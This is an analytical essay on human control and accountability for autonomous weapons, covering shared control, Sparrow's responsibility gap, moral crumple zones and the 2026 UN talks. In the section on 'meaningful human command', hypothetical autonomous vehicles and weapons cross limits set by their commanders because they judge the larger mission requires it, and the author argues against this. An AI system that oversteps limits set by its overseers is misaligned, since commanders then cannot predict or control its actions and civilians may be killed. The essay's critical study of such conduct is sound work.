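Some writers think human control over a weapon is spread across several people and stages rather than held by one person at one moment. In the version Just Security presents, engineers exercise judgment when they choose training data and design the display. Commanders exercise it when they decide whether to use the weapon, where, against what and for how long. Operators guide the weapon, observe it and end attacks that go wrong, but in some ways they have the least control.

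This fits the evidence from the Patriot, where decisions made years earlier about software and training shaped what a crew could do in a minute. It also places demands on people the public debate tends to ignore. Just Security warns that if lawyers don't take part early, engineers will in effect decide legal questions when they choose data. Commanders have to know how a particular system is likely to fail, though they don't need to learn to code.

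Spreading control over many people may, however, leave nobody in control at the moment of attack. For example, an engineer might train the planner's software on pictures that include few tracked farm machines. Testers try it in winter, when farmers keep those machines indoors. A staff officer confirms the evacuation from a day-old report. The planner relies on all three, and the drone destroys a harvester whose owner came back for his crop. Each person used some judgment, but nobody who knew about the gap in the data could also see that the harvest had begun.

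Supporters of shared control can answer that the chain was badly run and that each person should have passed on what they knew. The testers should have written "not tested in summer" on the record, and the planner should have been required to read it. This remedy works only if one person has the duty to put the information together and the right to refuse the mission, so shared control still needs a commander who holds more than a small share of it.

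### Agency shared with the machine

In *Human–Machine Autonomies* (2016), Lucy Suchman and Jutta Weber question whether it makes sense to divide control between a person and a machine. In their view, people and machines produce the ability to act together. A drone operator can act on a person 5,000 kilometres away only through cameras, software and radio links, which also shape what he notices and which choices he has. The question of whether he or the software chose the target may have no good answer.

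This describes the approver well. The software picked the vehicle, chose the order of the pictures and set the two-second window. His consent completed the attack, which neither he nor the software could have carried out alone. An investigator who studied only his consent would miss most of what caused the attack.

Dividing agency between people and machines makes it hard to assign responsibility, because a court cannot punish a machine for its share, however large. Suchman and Weber don't want to excuse people, and they use the analysis to ask who arranged the machine and its users in this way. Sven Nyholm (2018), writing mainly about self-driving cars and military robots, also allows that machines have a kind of agency. But he says they exercise it under human supervision, so the people who set the goals and can change or stop the machine are responsible. This is a sound answer in the case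 of the planner's superiors, but it again raises the question of how much supervision is enough.

### Meaningful human command

Hepworth and colleagues want to replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human command". They define meaningful human control as direct supervision by an operator who can intervene. They argue that in war, this supervision sacrifices the speed for which armies buy autonomy and depends on radio links that an enemy can attack. Under meaningful human command, the commander would state his intent and limits, and the machine would choose its own actions within them, as a human subordinate does under mission command.

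The term comes from Kate Devitt, who proposed it in 2023. She modelled it on the advance directives in which patients say how doctors should treat them if they can no longer decide. A commander would write down in advance which actions the weapon may take in which circumstances. Hepworth and colleagues rely more on the commander's intent, and they illustrate it with a fictional story about a robotic vehicle that carries an unconscious soldier to a hospital:

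1. The vehicle offers three routes, and the commander picks a partly covered one. He ranks concealment above speed.
2. He orders the vehicle to notify him, with a recommendation, if a deviation would add more than 5% to the journey time.
3. Dust makes the vehicle easier to see. It slows down, which adds 2–3%, and reports this.
4. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle asks for guidance, but the message doesn't get through.
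5. The vehicle takes the detour anyway. The commander hears about it partway through and approves.

Hepworth and colleagues present the detour as mission command working properly. They acknowledge that the vehicle exceeded its risk threshold, but it did so to serve the larger mission. A human driver would probably have done the same, and most people would want the driver to do so.

Suppose the vehicle instead carries a missile that it may fire only within the planner's square, and a gun drives 140 metres beyond the edge. The vehicle can't reach the commander, calculates that destroying the gun would serve his purpose, and fires. He may approve when he hears about it, but by then the missile may have killed a family sheltering beside the gun. If a machine may cross a limit whenever the larger purpose seems to require it, the limit is only advice, and the commander can no longer predict what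 his order permits. This kind of command might suit evacuation and supply, but weapons would have to stay within their limits on target, area and time even when the mission fails as a result.

The proposal is also presented as newer than it is. Under Horowitz and Scharre's conditions, a commander who sets limits in advance can already have meaningful control, so the complaint about constant supervision applies only to stricter accounts. The story also doesn't show that machines can do what it describes. In 2020 Robert Bunker judged that machines could only partly satisfy four principles of mission command, including shared understanding and initiative. Hepworth and colleagues change his assessment of all four to "yes", with qualifications for understanding and initiative, partly because the fictional vehicle satisfied them.

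### What a commander must foresee

Under Additional Protocol I, people who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also take feasible precautions to reduce harm to civilians, and must call off the attack if they expect that harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage. The United States hasn't joined the treaty but accepts similar rules.

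The law judges a commander by the information reasonably available to him at the time, not by what investigators learn afterwards. If test records show that he should expect several wrong attacks near a busy road, he can't later call them unforeseeable because he didn't know which vehicles would be attacked. The planner with the harvester has a stronger defence if nobody told him about the untested season, although a prosecutor would want to know whether he asked.

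An honest mistake isn't normally a war crime. The statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge, while the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as enough for unlawful attacks on civilians. Much carelessness falls short of a crime, and armies can deal with it through discipline. The state can owe compensation even if it punishes nobody.

The doctrine of command responsibility makes a commander liable when he knew or should have known that his forces were committing crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. A drone can't commit a crime, so the doctrine doesn't make him answer for a drone as he would for a sergeant, but he is still responsible for his own decision to launch it. The doctrine could still apply if subordinates who approve the drone's targets were knowingly approving unlawful ones and he let them continue.

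### Sparrow's gap

Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that if a sufficiently autonomous weapon killed someone unlawfully, nobody could fairly be blamed. He thought the programmers wouldn't be to blame if they had warned the army that the machine would sometimes choose wrongly, since they couldn't predict what it would learn. Nor would the commander, who gave the order but didn't determine which target the machine would choose. The machine can't suffer, so punishing it would be pointless. Since Sparrow believed that a just war requires somebody to be responsible for each death, he concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

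Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller replied in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016) that societies already accept some risk from things they build. An engineer isn't to blame for a bridge's failure if the bridge met a reasonable standard. Governments could likewise set a tolerable rate of wrongful killing for a weapon, and people would be to blame if they built, approved or used one that exceeded that rate. A death within the rate would be a terrible accident for which nobody was to blame. The reply works only if someone can measure the rate in war, when the enemy may build decoys to fool the weapon.

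Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens (2015) suggested that a senior person could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machine did. This would at least make generals careful about accepting it. But accepting responsibility gives nobody more control over the machine, and it would still be unfair, as Sparrow argued, to punish a person for something he could neither foresee nor prevent.

Hepworth and colleagues deny that there is a gap, because people always make a chain of decisions that ends in the weapon's use. Somebody did launch the weapon, but that doesn't settle whether anyone in the chain was at fault. For the planner's drone, with fixed software and a tested task, the gap looks small because people can foresee most of what the drone will do. The gap grows when the software changes after testing, or when a commander gives the weapon a purpose so broad that nobody could have listed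 the results.

### Blame for the nearest person

Madeleine Elish described a different failure in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that in a complex automated system, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the Air France crash of 2009. The Army board that wanted to reprimand a Patriot officer for not aborting a missile came close to shifting the blame in this way.

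Sparrow feared that nobody would be to blame, and Elish that the wrong person would be blamed. Both can happen after the same attack. If no single person's conduct explains the mistake, investigators under pressure to name somebody will find the approver's initials beside the target. Those initials record his consent to the attack, though a two-second approval gave him little control over it.

An operator who switches off a warning or approves targets while watching football still deserves blame, however poor the software is. Elish's argument is a reason to find out what the operator could have known and done, and then to ask the same about whoever set the pace. An army could make this easier by recording who decided that each review should take two seconds.

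*Statement on Box V* (2026), by the international campaign Stop Killer Robots, goes further and argues that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. This seems right for the approver but is less convincing for his superiors, who could fairly be held accountable for creating a procedure that nobody controlled.

### What governments agreed in September 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus. From 2024 a group of governmental experts worked on a draft under a Dutch ambassador, Robert in den Bosch. By then the talks had moved away from the word "meaningful". CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), the December draft, used "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Campaigners noticed the change and held an event in Geneva on what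 they called "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'", which UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, listed alongside the talks.

The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 128 countries agreed on the final text in early September. A few days later, In den Bosch presented it to diplomats. According to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he said that the text describes what a lethal autonomous weapon is and confirms that the law of war applies. He said it also requires control and human judgment to ensure compliance with that law, specifies how people exercise them, and covers responsibility and ways to reduce risks over a weapon's life.

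According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia, the United States and some others insisted on changes that weakened the text. The final version no longer mentions design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. The ICRC had told the group in August that requirements for testing, predictability and reliability were essential to meaningful human control. Without them, a state could meet the wording on control by giving a supervisor a working button and an unreadable display. In den Bosch said the measures on risk rest on people being able to understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects, which preserves part of the idea.

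The December draft also covered automation bias. Human Rights Watch doesn't list that passage among the cuts, but this is only weak evidence that it was kept.

Governments already disagree about what they accepted. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* describes how, during drafting, the chair moved the phrase on judgment and control from the part of the text on existing law to the part on obligations specific to these weapons, which suggested a new duty. But Türkiye stated, in another transcript from the United Nations, that the references to control and human judgment create no legal standard beyond existing law and don't require constant direct control. The planner's superiors could accept that reading without changing anything.

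### The November conference and the case for a treaty

The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 to decide what to do with the text, and reached a compromise early the next morning. An expert group has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol, Anews reports. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the mandate uses "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible, while the ICRC regretted what it saw as a missed opportunity.

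Most of the convention's members had wanted to negotiate a binding treaty. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour, 70 of which belong to the convention. In October, 163 states had called in a UN General Assembly committee for negotiations on an instrument. But the convention works by consensus, so a few powerful states can block what the majority wants.

Supporters want binding rules because armies already use such weapons and will find it harder to change their habits once they depend on them. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots made this argument in a joint appeal (Human Rights Watch, 2026). Austria told the preparatory meeting that without common rules, each country would interpret the law differently, which would weaken it. The ICRC also fears that police forces, armed groups and criminals will acquire weapons that target people.

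Stop Killer Robots (2026) also objects on ethical grounds, warning that talks about legal compliance can play down the wider importance of human control over force. On that view, using an autonomous weapon to hunt people would be wrong even if the weapon never broke the law.

Russia told the same meeting that existing law fully covers weapons with AI and that it had heard no convincing argument for new bans. It accepts that human control helps to ensure compliance with the law, but wants each state to choose the form that control takes. It also expects autonomous weapons to reduce some of the harm of war. The United States has also argued that existing law is enough. Türkiye wants the group's work to remain a record of common ground rather than become the basis of a treaty.

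The claim about reduced harm is worth taking seriously, because a drone that reliably told a gun from a harvester could spare people whom a frightened soldier might shoot. That claim supports using weapons that have passed demanding tests, but Russia was among the states that had the words about predictability and reliability removed. Letting each state decide what form control takes would also allow one army to count the approver's two seconds as control while another required a proper review.

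Enforcement is a more serious difficulty for supporters of a treaty. Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't tell from the outside of a drone whether its software selects targets. A treaty could still require states to keep records of tests, orders and software versions, which would give military lawyers and courts something to examine. A treaty that only repeated the words "control and human judgment" would help much less. The expert group has two years to decide how long a weapon may act without contact, over what area and against which targets, and how much time and information a person needs before their consent counts.
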